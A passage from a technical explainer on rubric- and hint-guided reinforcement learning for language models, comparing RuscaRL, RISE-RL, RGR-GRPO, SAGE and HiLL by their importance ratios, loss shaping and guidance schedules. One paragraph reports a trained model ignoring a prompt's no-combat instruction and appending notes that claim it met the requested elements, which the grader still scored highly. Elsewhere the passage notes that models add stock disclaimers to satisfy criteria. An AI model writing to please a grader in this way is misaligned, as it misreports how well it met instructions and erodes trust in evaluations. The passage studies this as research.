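|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric reward alone | 1.75 | 1.46 | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| RuscaRL | 5,424.62 | 2.19 | 321 | 11 | 7 |

Most of the mean of 5,424.62 comes from one answer with a ratio of 2,638,481.94. If there was one answer for each of the 500 test questions, this one contributes about 5,277, or 97% of the mean. Removing it would lower the mean to about 148, and removing all seven answers with ratios above 100 would lower it to about 2.5.

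The largest ratio, 2.6 million, is also hard to believe, and seems more likely to be a calculation error than a real result. No token can have a probability above 1, so the original model would have had to give this answer's tokens an average probability of at most one in 2.6 million. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, so even choosing tokens uniformly at random would give each a higher probability, about one in 150,000. Yet the answer scored 0.54 higher than the original model's own reply, so it was presumably readable.

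The medians and the counts above 2 don't depend on a few extreme answers, and they show that RuscaRL moved the model further from its starting point than rubric reward alone did. They don't show what changed, because the ratio rises both when a model starts putting every answer under headings and when it learns to consider pregnancy as a cause of nausea.

Better evidence comes from a test in which Zhou and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 answers to each question and kept the best. The model trained with RuscaRL stayed ahead of both the original model and one trained with rubric rewards alone, even at 2,048 samples, so RuscaRL did more than make the model's existing good answers more frequent. However, Qwen3-32B judged the answers both in this test and during training, so some of the advantage may come from learning what that grader scores highly.

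### Showing only what the model keeps missing

RuscaRL picks criteria at random, so part of the prompt covers criteria the model already meets. *RISE-RL* (Rubric-Informed Selective Exploration; Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) chooses them according to the model's mistakes. In that paper's own runs, RuscaRL did worse than rubric reward alone.

The model first writes eight answers to the natural prompt, and the grader checks each one against every criterion. Each criterion then gets a priority:

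priority = weight × number of answers that failed it

The five criteria with the highest priorities go into the prompt, or fewer if the model failed fewer than five. The following example uses invented weights and failure counts for a question like the one about nausea:

| Criterion | Weight | Failures out of 8 | Priority | In the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about other symptoms | 7 | 6 | 42 | Yes |
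| Warns about dehydration | 4 | 7 | 28 | Yes |
| Says when to go to a hospital | 9 | 3 | 27 | Yes |
| Suggests keeping a record of meals | 2 | 8 | 16 | Yes |
| Advises small sips of clear fluid | 5 | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| Lists several possible causes | 6 | 1 | 6 | No |
| Answers the question directly | 5 | 0 | 0 | No |

Ranking by weight alone would have included the last two, which the model almost always gets right, and left out dehydration, which it almost always omits. A weakness of the formula is that a trivial criterion can make the list just because the model never meets it, as the record of meals does here.

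RISE-RL adds the chosen criteria to the end of the user's message, after a mild phrase such as "please pay attention to the following aspects". Unlike RuscaRL's template, this wording doesn't tell the model to keep the criteria out of its answer. The model writes eight more answers, and the grader scores them against the full rubric, because an answer can meet the five listed criteria and get worse on the rest. RISE-RL keeps only the guided answers that score above the average of the natural ones. It trains on them through a separate auxiliary loss, so they are never compared with the natural answers inside a GRPO group.

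### How many criteria, and which ones

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on writing with one, five, ten or all of the failed criteria in the prompt. Five gave the best scores on both writing benchmarks. The researchers suggest that a single criterion may reflect a grader's mistake, while a long list includes minor or conflicting requirements that distract from the task.

The paper tested the choice of criteria on science questions from two benchmarks, ResearchQA, which has long answers graded with rubrics, and GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple-choice. The row for rubric reward alone comes from the paper's main results for the same model.

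| Qwen3-4B | ResearchQA | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric reward alone | 74.5 | 47.7 | 61.1 |
| Five random criteria | 76.1 | 42.9 | 59.5 |
| Five criteria with the highest weights | 76.0 | 45.0 | 60.5 |
| Five criteria by weight × failures | 77.1 | 49.1 | 63.1 |

Poorly chosen criteria led to a lower average score than no criteria. They raised the score on ResearchQA, which is graded with a rubric, but lowered it on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple choice. The models may have become better at covering the points a grader looks for but slightly worse at science. This interpretation is tentative because GPQA-Diamond is small and scores on it varied by one to three points when Hou and colleagues retested the same model.

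Dropping the filter and learning from all the guided answers, with negative weights for the below-average ones, also brought the average below that of rubric reward alone, to 60.4.

### RISE-RL against rubric reward alone

In the main comparison, Hou and colleagues trained separate models for writing, chat, health and science, and tested all of them on natural prompts. The baseline used the same data, grader and settings, but no criteria in the prompt.

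| | Qwen3-4B, reward alone | Qwen3-4B, RISE-RL | Qwen3-14B, reward alone | Qwen3-14B, RISE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 70.9 | 72.2 | 76.9 | 77.4 |
| CreativeWriting-V3 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 64.9 | 71.0 |
| Arena-Hard-v2 (chat) | 20.8 | 20.9 | 49.9 | 58.0 |
| HealthBench | 52.0 | 52.3 | 57.9 | 59.4 |
| LLMEval-Med | 71.9 | 72.2 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| MedQA | 68.4 | 69.4 | 78.2 | 81.6 |
| ResearchQA | 74.5 | 77.1 | 77.3 | 79.0 |
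| GPQA-Diamond | 47.7 | 49.1 | 56.0 | 59.6 |
| Average | 56.2 | 57.5 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

RISE-RL scored higher on every benchmark, but several of the 4B model's gains are too small to mean much. The 14B model gained the most in chat and creative writing. On CreativeWriting-V3, rubric reward alone left its score unchanged from before training, at 64.9, and RISE-RL added 6 points. Each score is the average of three tests of one trained model, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ.

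Hou and colleagues also compared their method, RISE-RL, with a baseline given about as much computation, a comparison that was missing for hints. On writing with Qwen3-4B, RISE-RL took 21.5 hours and averaged 59.4 over the two writing benchmarks. The baseline, trained with rubric reward alone, averaged 57.1 after 17.4 hours and 58.2 after 21.1 hours. So about half of the apparent gain came from training for longer, leaving a gain of 1.2 points. Training the baseline for 24.8 hours lowered its average to 57.2.

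The researchers then checked whether the gains came from criteria that the model had found hard. From the 391 criteria for 16 health questions, they picked the 230 that Qwen3-4B had met in at most two of eight answers before training. After 300 training steps, the RISE-RL model met 33.1% of these on natural prompts, compared with 25.9% for the model trained with rubric reward alone. It was also ahead on the criteria that the untrained model usually met, 86.2% to 82.5%. Oddly, the two models were almost level overall at step 200 and the gap appeared after that, even though RISE-RL shows criteria only early in training.

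A model can meet some of the hard criteria with little more than a standard sentence. For a question about travel in late pregnancy, one criterion required a medical disclaimer and advice to see an obstetric provider before traveling. The untrained model failed it in all eight answers and the baseline still failed it in five of eight, while RISE-RL's model met it every time. That advice may be exactly what the user needs, but a model can learn to add it without understanding the risks of the trip.

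A writing sample from the 14B model gives a stronger sign of writing for a grader. The prompt asked for a scene from a Roman gladiator's day, without combat, that included sensory details, emotions and political context. RISE-RL's model wrote a fight anyway, then added notes after the story listing how it had covered the three requested elements. The grader still gave it the best score of the four models for following instructions. The model trained with rubric reward alone also wrote a fight and added a similar note, so the habit may come from the reward rather than from seeing the criteria.

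### Revising an answer with the criteria it failed

RuscaRL and RISE-RL show the model criteria as it starts a new answer, whereas RGR-GRPO, the method in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), has it revise an answer it has already written. RGR-GRPO samples seven rollouts from the natural prompt and selects the highest-scoring one. If that answer meets every criterion, the model writes an eighth in the ordinary way. If not, the model is given the question, the best answer and the criteria that answer failed, and it revises the answer. The revision joins the other seven in the GRPO group.

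As in ICPO, each group contains at most one guided rollout. Here the guided rollout starts from the model's own answer, so the model can keep what was already good and change only what the grader marked down.

Bi and colleagues used about 10,000 training questions from subjects such as physics, chemistry and finance. Most of these have a right answer, so a rubric can reveal it. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a reference solution for each question and then a rubric based on that solution. The rubric has factual criteria for intermediate and final results, and process criteria for the reasoning. An answer that meets all the factual criteria gets the full reward, even if its method differs from the reference solution.

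Showing the model the criteria it failed can reveal the answer. In the earlier question about the shop's price cut, if the model's best answer claims that the two changes cancel out, the failed criteria include "States that the final price is 4% below the original". The revision prompt then contains the solution, and the model can correct its last line without understanding the mistake, as with Xia and colleagues' factored equation. If its best answer gets the 4% drop right but doesn't explain it, the failed criterion requires an explanation, which the model still has to work out. A criterion that requires more context in a medical reply also reveals much less than one that states the final price.

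With Qwen2.5-7B, RGR-GRPO improved average results by 7.0% in mathematics, 5.4% in physics, 8.4% in chemistry and 6.6% in general reasoning, compared with GRPO that rewarded only correct final answers. These gains combine the effects of grading with a rubric and showing the rubric to the model. Grading accounts for at least part of the gains, since the rubric reward gave the highest average of the three kinds of reward that Bi and colleagues tried without guidance.

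## Choosing which prompt the update is computed under

Once a guided answer has a score, GRPO raises or lowers the answer's probability given a particular prompt. The model wrote the answer in reply to the question plus the guidance, but users will send the question alone. SAGE and HiLL adjust the probability given the question plus the guidance, while RuscaRL, ICPO and Guide-GRPO adjust it given the question alone. Switching between the two prompts is a small change in the code, but in one experiment it changed the trained model's score by more than 10 points.

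### Two gradients from one answer

Write P(answer | prompt) for the probability that the model gives a certain answer to a certain prompt, and A for the answer's advantage. The two updates are:

guided prompt: A × ∇ log P(answer | question + guidance)

natural prompt: A × ∇ log P(answer | question)

The symbol ∇, the gradient, is the direction to move the model's weights to increase the quantity that follows it fastest. When the advantage is negative, the update moves the weights the opposite way.

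In the earlier example, the model solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 with a hint that gives away the factors. The guided-prompt update makes the model better at solving the equation when the prompt includes the factors. The natural-prompt update makes it more likely to write the factors without the hint, which is closer to what a user needs. But the hint made it unnecessary to search for the factors, so the answer doesn't include that search, and the model may learn the factors of this equation without learning how to factor other equations.

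The guided-prompt update can still help with natural prompts, because the model uses the same weights for both. For a small step, the effect is roughly:

change in log P(answer | question) ≈ step size × A × (guided gradient · natural gradient)

The dot is the dot product, which is large when two directions agree and zero when they are perpendicular. Training with the hint also makes the answer more likely without it if the gradients agree, but if they are perpendicular, the model improves only when it has the hint. *Teach to Learn* found that updates from hinted and unhinted attempts were often close to perpendicular, so training with the hint may not improve the model's answers without it.

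The natural-prompt update doesn't depend on such transfer, but Liao and colleagues object that it doesn't follow the gradient of any on-policy objective, meaning one in which the model learns from answers sampled under the same prompt it is trained on. Ordinary trial and error works because the model's common mistakes appear often in the group, where they get negative advantages. Suppose that without a hint the model nearly always makes a sign error in the quadratic formula. With the hint it factors instead, so the sign error never appears in the group. Training can then reduce the error only indirectly, by making other answers more likely.

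Several hint methods compute the update under the guided prompt, and Xia and colleagues present this as a principle that hint methods share. But Guide-GRPO, also a hint method, computes the update under the prompt without the hint.

### RuscaRL's three ratios

GRPO also uses an importance ratio that depends on the prompt. RuscaRL samples answers to 64 questions and then updates the model twice, with 32 questions each time. By the second update, the model differs slightly from the version that wrote the answers. GRPO accounts for this by multiplying each token's gradient by the importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the model being updated divided by its probability under a reference distribution. Ideally, the reference is the distribution that sampled the token. In ordinary GRPO, the ratio is exactly 1 at the first update and close to 1 afterwards.

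With guidance, both the top and the bottom of this fraction require a choice of prompt. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three combinations:

| Prompt on top / prompt below | HealthBench-500 | LLMEval-Med | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural / natural | 56.4 | 65.3 | 63.5 | 56.5 |
| Natural / guided | 44.8 | 53.8 | 63.2 | 57.1 |
| Guided / guided | 45.7 | 55.7 | 62.8 | 57.0 |

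MedMCQA is another multiple-choice medical exam, and neither exam score depends much on the ratio. But on HealthBench-500, the two lower scores are below the 52.0 that the model reached with rubric reward alone, so showing the model its criteria helped there only with the first ratio.

RuscaRL also removes the criteria from the prompt about a fifth of the way through training. After that, the guided and natural prompts are identical, so the three ratios are too. If these runs followed the usual schedule, the gap of more than 10 points must have arisen in the first fifth of training, and the rest of training didn't close it.

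The best-scoring ratio compares the model's current probability under the natural prompt with its probability under the same prompt before the update. It leaves out the prompt that produced the answer, so it isn't a true correction for having sampled the answer with help. At the first update the ratio is 1 for every token, so GRPO reinforces a guided answer as if the model had written it unaided. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the ratio as a way to keep each update small. As in ordinary GRPO, the ratio is stable because it starts at 1 and doesn't move far.

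They call the natural-over-guided ratio the theoretically correct one and attribute its low score to high variance. Variance probably contributes, but the ratio also isn't fully correct.

### Why a ratio for each token isn't enough

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution using samples from another. If guidance makes an answer 16 times more likely, the answer turns up 16 times too often, so each copy should count for one sixteenth. This weight applies to the whole answer because the reward does. It is the product of the ratios for all the answer's tokens, where each ratio is the token's probability without guidance divided by its probability with guidance. GRPO instead weights each token by only its own ratio.

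For an example, go back to the milder hint, which suggests factoring the left-hand side. Treat the answer as three tokens, with invented probabilities:

| | "Factor" | "(x − 2)(x − 3)" | "2 or 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the hint | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability without the hint | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Weight, natural / natural | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight, natural / guided | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
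| Weight, full correction | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The whole answer has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 with the hint and 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.032 without it. The correct weight for every token is therefore 0.032 / 0.512 = 0.0625.

The per-token ratio gives the first token twice the correct weight, the second 8 times and the third 16 times. The last token's own ratio is 1, because the model finishes equally well with or without the hint once it has the factors. But the model seldom reaches that point without the hint, and the per-token ratio doesn't account for this. Training with it therefore mostly teaches the model how to finish, and gives the smallest weight to the decision to factor, the part the model was missing.

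Ordinary GRPO also uses one ratio per token and so has the same flaw, but the flaw does little harm there because the ratios stay close to 1. Guidance can move the ratios very far from 1.

Clipping adds to the problem. GRPO stops adjusting a token once its ratio has moved far enough in the intended direction, which typically means below 0.8 for a token being made less likely. If the three-token answer had been wrong, the first two ratios, 0.125 and 0.5, would already be below that limit, so GRPO would leave those tokens alone as if it had already reduced them. GRPO's standard formula also doesn't cap high ratios when the advantage is negative. If a failed answer contains a token with a probability of 0.5 without the guidance and 0.01 with it, the token's ratio is 50 and it gets 50 times the usual push. Occasional pushes this large give the updates high variance.

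Using the correct weight for the whole answer wouldn't fix the method, because removing the bias that guidance introduces also removes the extra push toward guided answers. In the example, the hint produces 16 times as many successes, but each gets a sixteenth of the weight. Before GRPO rescales the rewards within a group, the average update would therefore be the same as without the hint. Guidance could still make the updates less noisy, but not for long answers. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% less likely without the guidance, the whole answer gets a weight of about 0.00004.

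So the natural-over-natural ratio works partly because it does not correct the bias. The model learns to imitate its own best guided answers, and the update does not down-weight them.

### An experiment with the opposite result

Liao and colleagues made a similar comparison on mathematics, and the guided prompt did better. They trained Qwen3-4B on the 4,500 problems it had never solved, with SAGE adding a hint only when every attempt without one had failed. When they kept the hint in the prompt for the update, the model averaged 59.2 on six benchmarks, tested without hints. The average was 56.5 when they sampled the rollouts the same way but computed the update under the natural prompt.

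The two experiments differ in model, subject, reward and type of guidance, but the difference in how their groups are composed may matter most. When SAGE gives a hint, all the rollouts in the group share it, so their scores are comparable and the guided-prompt update trains the model to prefer the attempts that worked with that hint. If the update uses the natural prompt instead, the model's usual mistakes go uncorrected because the group contains no answers sampled from that prompt.

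A RuscaRL group contains answers written with all of the criteria, some of them, and none. When the update is computed under the natural prompt, GRPO compares eight answers to the same question and makes the thorough ones more likely and the thin ones less likely. When it is computed under the guided prompts, GRPO adjusts each answer under the prompt it was written with. An answer written with ten criteria usually scores above average, so it becomes more likely when the prompt includes those criteria. An answer written with none usually scores below average, so it becomes less likely under the natural prompt. Training under the natural prompt therefore mostly discourages answers without showing the model what to write instead. This would explain why the guided-over-guided version did worse than never showing the criteria.

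On this account, each method's choice of prompt suits how it builds groups. No one seems to have tested this by running RuscaRL with groups that share a single set of criteria, or SAGE with groups that mix hinted and unhinted attempts. Zhou and colleagues' result also doesn't settle the question for rubrics, since RuscaRL did worse than rubric reward alone when Hou and colleagues ran it on their own data.

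### Giving rare tokens more weight

In the three-token example, the natural-over-guided ratio gave the least weight to the token that mattered most. One remedy is to pass the ratio through a shaping function before using it:

f(x) = x / (x + c)

Here x is the ratio and c is a small constant such as 0.1. The function rises steeply when x is near zero and flattens as x grows, so an increase in a rare token's probability counts for much more than the same increase in a common token's.

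Without shaping, the weight on a token's gradient is x itself. With shaping, it becomes cx / (x + c)². For c = 0.1, the three tokens change like this:

| | "Factor" | "(x − 2)(x − 3)" | "2 or 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight without shaping | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight with shaping | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The order of the weights reverses, and most of the learning now goes to the decision to factor. These weights are no closer to a proper correction, which would weight all three tokens equally. Shaping deliberately biases the update toward tokens the model wouldn't have written by itself.

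The weight peaks at x = c and falls for smaller values. A token with a ratio of 0.001 gets a weight of about 0.01, which is ten times its weight without shaping but still very small. If the model would almost never write the key step unaided, shaping the ratio does little to make that step more likely.

RISE-RL uses the same function differently. Hou and colleagues took it from LUFFY, which imports solutions from a stronger model. For each guided answer, they remove the criteria from the prompt, feed the finished answer back to the model one token at a time, and record the probability x that the model gives each token under the natural prompt. The loss for the token is −log(x / (x + 0.1)), whereas ordinary imitation would use −log x. They use no importance ratio for guided answers.

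With the logarithm, the weight on the gradient is 0.1 / (x + 0.1):

| Probability under the natural prompt | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RISE-RL | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Unlike the shaped ratio, RISE-RL gives the tokens that the model is least likely to write almost the same weight as ordinary imitation does. It cuts the weight of common tokens by up to about 90%. However, an unlikely token isn't necessarily important. It could begin the sentence that asks a patient about pregnancy or just be an unusual adjective, and the formula gives both the same high weight.

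In short runs with Qwen3-4B, training with the shaped loss gave higher scores than ordinary imitation on HealthBench and LLMEval-Med. Both used the same overall coefficient for the guidance loss. Since a model gives high probability to most of the tokens in its own text, ordinary imitation has a much stronger effect at the same coefficient. The runs therefore differ in the amount of imitation as well as its focus, and ordinary imitation might have done better with a smaller coefficient.

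### Keeping guided answers out of the group's average

Guided answers can also affect training through the group's average score. Suppose the model writes eight natural answers, two scoring 0.4, four scoring 0.5 and two scoring 0.6, and then eight guided answers that all score 0.8. If all sixteen go into one GRPO group, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.65:

| | Score | Advantage among natural answers | Advantage in a shared group |
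|---|---|---|---|
| Best natural answers | 0.6 | +1.41 | −0.32 |
| Middling natural answers | 0.5 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Worst natural answers | 0.4 | −1.41 | −1.58 |
| Guided answers | 0.8 | not in the group | +0.95 |

When guided and unaided answers share a group, GRPO makes even the model's best unaided answers less likely, though it penalizes them less than the worst ones. ICPO limits this effect by allowing only one guided answer in eight, while RuscaRL allows up to seven.

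RISE-RL avoids it by computing two losses and adding them:

total loss = GRPO loss on the natural answers + λ × guidance loss

The natural answers form their own group, so their advantages are the same as in ordinary training. For each guided answer, RISE-RL calculates a gain by subtracting the natural average from the answer's score and dividing by the standard deviation of the natural scores. In the example, the gain is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.071, or about 4.2. RISE-RL discards guided answers whose gain is zero or negative. It caps the remaining gains at 5, because the division can produce very large values when the natural scores are nearly equal. It then multiplies each remaining answer's shaped loss, averaged over the answer's tokens, by the gain.

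The coefficient λ is 0.05 for writing and chat and 0.01 for health and science. Multiplying the gain of 4.2 by 0.05 gives about 0.2, compared with an advantage of 0.95 in the shared group. The guided answers therefore have much less influence in this example, even before shaping reduces the weight of common tokens.

Hou and colleagues compared this design with a coupled version that put guided and natural answers into one group, keeping the method of choosing criteria and generating guided answers the same. The separate loss scored higher on all four benchmarks they tried, two for writing and two for health, again with Qwen3-4B. This supports the separate-loss design as a whole, but it doesn't show that the group average caused the coupled version's lower scores. Separating the losses also let them reduce the strength of the guidance, which a shared group doesn't allow.

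Their test of the reward filter changed fewer things at once. Without the filter, and with negative weights for below-average guided answers, the score on ResearchQA fell from 77.1 to 75.9 and the score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 49.1 to 45.0. The drop on GPQA-Diamond is larger, but that benchmark is also noisier.

The shaped loss itself may explain why the negative weights hurt. It concentrates on tokens that the model rarely writes under the natural prompt. That makes sense for making a good answer more likely, but pushing those tokens down does little to make a bad answer less likely, because the model hardly ever produces them anyway. A common mistake, with a probability of 0.9, gets only about a tenth of the weight.

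### When success with a hint implies success without it

SAGE and HiLL update under the guided prompt, so they need some other reason to expect the benefit to reach natural prompts. Xia and colleagues offer one in the form of a mathematical bound on hint reliance. For a single answer, reliance is:

log P(answer | question + hint) − log P(answer | question)

HiLL averages this over the correct answers that the model gives with the hint. Let p_h be the model's success rate with the hint and p its success rate without it. The probability of giving a particular correct answer is the probability of being correct at all, multiplied by the probability of choosing that answer among the correct ones:

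P(answer | question + hint) = p_h × P(answer | question + hint, correct)

P(answer | question) = p × P(answer | question, correct)

Taking logarithms and subtracting the second line from the first splits the reliance in two:

log(p_h / p) + log [P(answer | question + hint, correct) / P(answer | question, correct)]

The first part is the same for every answer. The second, averaged over the correct hinted answers, is by definition the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. So:

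average reliance = log(p_h / p) + KL divergence

A KL divergence is never negative, so average reliance is at least log(p_h / p). Rearranging gives the bound:

p ≥ p_h × exp(−average reliance)

Suppose the model solves a question 1% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one. The reliance is then at least log(0.5 / 0.01) = log 50, or about 3.91. It equals log 50 only if the KL divergence is zero, which means that the hint makes the solutions the model already finds unaided 50 times more frequent without changing their relative frequencies. If the hint leads to solutions the model would rarely write without it, reliance is higher. At a reliance of 6, the KL divergence is about 2.09, and the bound guarantees a success rate of only 0.12% without the hint, compared with the true rate of 1%.

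The bound describes the model before the update. All its probabilities come from the same set of weights, so it can't predict how much p will rise after training on the hinted answers. HiLL's better benchmark scores therefore don't confirm a prediction of the bound, although Xia and colleagues say they do. If reliance were zero, the bound would guarantee that the model already does at least as well without the hint, so there would be no reason to give it. HiLL is meant to help on questions the model almost always fails, and a hint that makes it succeed often on those questions must have high reliance.

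The identity still gives a reason to prefer one hint over another. HiLL compares several hints for the same question, so p is the same for all of them. If two hints produce the same success rate, any difference in reliance comes from the KL divergence, and the hint with lower reliance leads to solutions more like the model's own. Practice on such solutions should carry over better, although the bound doesn't prove it.

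When success rates differ, the discount also penalizes a hint for helping more. Raising success from 1% to three in eight requires at least 1.1 more reliance than raising it to one in eight, because log 3 is about 1.1. HiLL's score for producing mixed groups has the opposite effect.

Unlike the bound, HiLL divides each answer's reliance by its number of tokens before averaging, so that long answers don't get high values just for being long. It multiplies the hint's score by exp(−reliance per token / 0.3). Without the division, even the minimum reliance of 3.91 would shrink the score to about two millionths of its value. For a 500-token answer, that minimum is 0.0078 per token, and the hint keeps 97% of its score.

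But dividing by the answer's length removes the guarantee, so the result is only a rule of thumb for ranking hints. Putting 0.0078 into the bound would give a success rate of at least 49.6% without the hint, when the true rate is 1%. Multiplying by the length again would restore the original value for a single answer, but not for an average over answers of different lengths. HiLL also estimates this average from at most seven correct answers, since it skips the calculation when all eight succeed.

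The discount seems to work as a rule of thumb. Reliance per token stayed low with it and climbed steadily during training without it. Xia and colleagues also varied the constant 0.3 on Llama-3.2-3B. A larger constant penalized reliance less, so it rescued more groups but with hints that the model relied on more. All three values they tried gave better benchmark scores than no discount.

They also lowered reliance by changing how HiLL presents the hint. SAGE introduces its hints with a sentence such as "Here is a hint to help you:", and in Xia and colleagues' trials, this led the model to begin answers with phrases like "Given the hint". A model without a hint would almost never write that, so the phrase raises reliance without affecting the mathematics. HiLL leaves out the introduction and places the hint directly after the question.

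## Withdrawing the guidance during training

Users' prompts don't include this guidance, so most methods stop it well before training ends and let the model practise without it. RuscaRL withdraws the guidance on a schedule fixed in advance, while RISE-RL stops it once the rewards suggest that it adds little further benefit. Guide-GRPO, SAGE and HiLL have no set end point and stop giving hints for each question as soon as the model solves it unaided.

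### RuscaRL's schedule

RuscaRL multiplies every rollout's share of the rubric by a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The curve depends on training progress t, which goes from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end:

share remaining = 1 / (1 + e^(125 × (t − 0.2)))

The 0.2 is the midpoint, where half of the guidance remains, and the 125 is the steepness. In a run of 500 steps the midpoint is step 100. For the ten-criterion rubric about nausea, the prompts in a group of eight would contain:

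| Step | Share remaining | Criteria for rollout 1 | Rollout 4 | Rollout 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 99% | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 90 | 92% | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 100 | 50% | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 110 | 8% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guidance falls from 92% to 8% within 20 steps. The model then trains for almost 400 steps with no criteria in its prompts.

Zhou and colleagues compared this sigmoid schedule with three others, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on health conversations. One kept the full guidance throughout, one reduced it linearly (1 − t), and one followed a power curve, (1 − t)^n, for several values of n. The sigmoid did best, and constant guidance did much worse. Zhou and colleagues think the linear and power schedules did worse than the sigmoid probably because the model had the criteria for too long and came to rely on them.

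The two schedules differ in how much guidance they give as well as in shape, though. Averaged over the whole run, the model sees half of the guidance under the linear schedule and a fifth under the sigmoid, so the sigmoid might perform better because it gives less help rather than because it ends the help quickly. A power curve with n = 4 also averages a fifth but tapers off slowly, so comparing it with the sigmoid would test the shape alone.

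The curve's steepness and midpoint matter less than the choice of curve. RuscaRL beat rubric reward alone over a wide range of values for both and got worse only at the extremes. A very steep curve made training unstable, and a very late midpoint made the model rely too much on the criteria. Zhou and colleagues kept the steepness at 125 for every model but varied the midpoint from 0.1 for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 0.3 for Llama-3.2-3B. They tuned the schedule on HealthBench, where they also report their main results, so it may suit that benchmark better than others.

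### A reproduction in which the reward collapsed

Hou and colleagues used RuscaRL to train separate models for writing, chat, health and science, each for 500 steps with the same steepness and midpoint. They published reward curves for two of the runs, Qwen3-4B on writing and Qwen3-14B on chat. In both, the average reward was high while the prompts included the criteria, but it dropped abruptly around step 100. It then climbed slowly without returning to the level it had reached with guidance.

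Some drop is unavoidable. Before step 100, seven of the eight prompts in a group list criteria that the grader will check, and soon afterwards none do. Scores would fall for the same reason in a class that moved from open-book to closed-book exams, however much the students had learned. A fairer test is how the finished models compare with models that never had the criteria:

| Average of eight benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
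|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.2 | 57.1 |
| RuscaRL | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Rubric reward alone | 56.2 | 67.2 |

RuscaRL fails this test badly. Rubric reward alone added about 9 and 10 points, and RuscaRL added 0.9 and 1.8.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. The 14B writing model fell from 64.9 to 42.8 on CreativeWriting-V3. The reward collapsed in two runs, the 14B chat run and the 4B writing run. The 14B chat model still rose from 21.1 to 46.0 on Arena-Hard-v2, not far below the 49.9 it reached with rubric reward alone. The 4B writing model barely improved, finishing at 56.8 on WritingBench, compared with 56.1 before training and 70.9 with rubric reward alone.

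### Why the results differ

The choice of model doesn't seem to explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues also trained a 4B Qwen3 model on health, and RuscaRL beat rubric reward alone by about 7 points on HealthBench-500. In Hou and colleagues' reproduction, it lost by more than 8 points on the full HealthBench. The grader is also an unlikely cause. Hou and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, and when Zhou and colleagues tried that grader on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RuscaRL scored 56.6, about the same as with their own grader.

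An abrupt schedule can't be the whole explanation either. The original run had about 350 steps, so guidance fell from 92% to 8% in 14 steps, faster than in the reproduction. RISE-RL stops guidance in a single step, and its benchmark scores kept improving afterwards.

The two runs differ more in their data. The original run went through the same 4,500 conversations five times, and a midpoint of 0.2 falls at the end of the first pass, so the model trained on each question about once with criteria and then four times without them. The reproduction used a larger collection of prompts, with nearly 30,000 for health alone. Its 500 steps covered the health and science questions little more than once, so most of the questions after step 100 were new to the model. The original withdrawal may have worked because the model practised the same questions again without help, though neither paper tests this.

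Hou and colleagues tentatively suggest that a prompt full of criteria distracts the model from the user's request and leads to answers very unlike its natural ones. Putting such different answers into one GRPO group could then make the updates unstable. Their comparison of coupled and separate losses supports the claim about instability. RISE-RL also applies GRPO to natural answers from the first step, so the model has already practiced answering without guidance when the guidance ends. Early RuscaRL groups provide little such practice. But the original runs used the same mixed groups and did well, so mixing can only be part of the explanation.

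The prompt used to compute RuscaRL's importance ratio could matter as much as any of these. In the original experiments, using the wrong one lowered the HealthBench-500 score by more than 10 points, which is larger than the average shortfall in the reproduction. Hou and colleagues list the schedule, the grader and the learning rate among their settings for RuscaRL, but not this prompt.

The reproduction was also a baseline for a rival method, RISE-RL, so its authors had little reason to make it perform as well as possible. They adjusted RISE-RL's guidance strength by domain and its stopping step by model and domain, but used a midpoint of 0.2 for RuscaRL in every case. RuscaRL also trained with a small penalty for drifting from the original model, which the run with rubric reward alone did not have. Both papers have authors at Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, and one of RISE-RL's authors worked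 with several of RuscaRL's on the dataset used in the reproduction. These ties make a misunderstanding of the method less likely, but they also mean that the check wasn't independent. Limited tuning could explain a few points of the shortfall, though probably not 8. The safest conclusion is that RuscaRL's schedule needs to be retuned for new data.

### Letting the rewards decide

In RISE-RL, Hou and colleagues choose when to withdraw the criteria by measuring how much they still help. At each training step, they subtract the average reward of answers written without the criteria from that of answers written with them. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. They do a preliminary run, find the step at which the smoothed gap levels off, and stop the guidance at that step in the real run. For Qwen3-14B, this was step 60 on health tasks and step 80 on writing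 tasks.

They then varied the stopping step for the 14B health model:

| Guidance ends at step | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | MedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 57.9 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 70.85 |
| 20 | 58.5 | 76.8 | 80.7 | 72.00 |
| 40 | 59.3 | 77.5 | 80.4 | 72.39 |
| 60 | 59.4 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 73.11 |
| 100 | 59.2 | 76.2 | 80.6 | 71.99 |
| Never | 56.0 | 77.0 | 80.2 | 71.06 |

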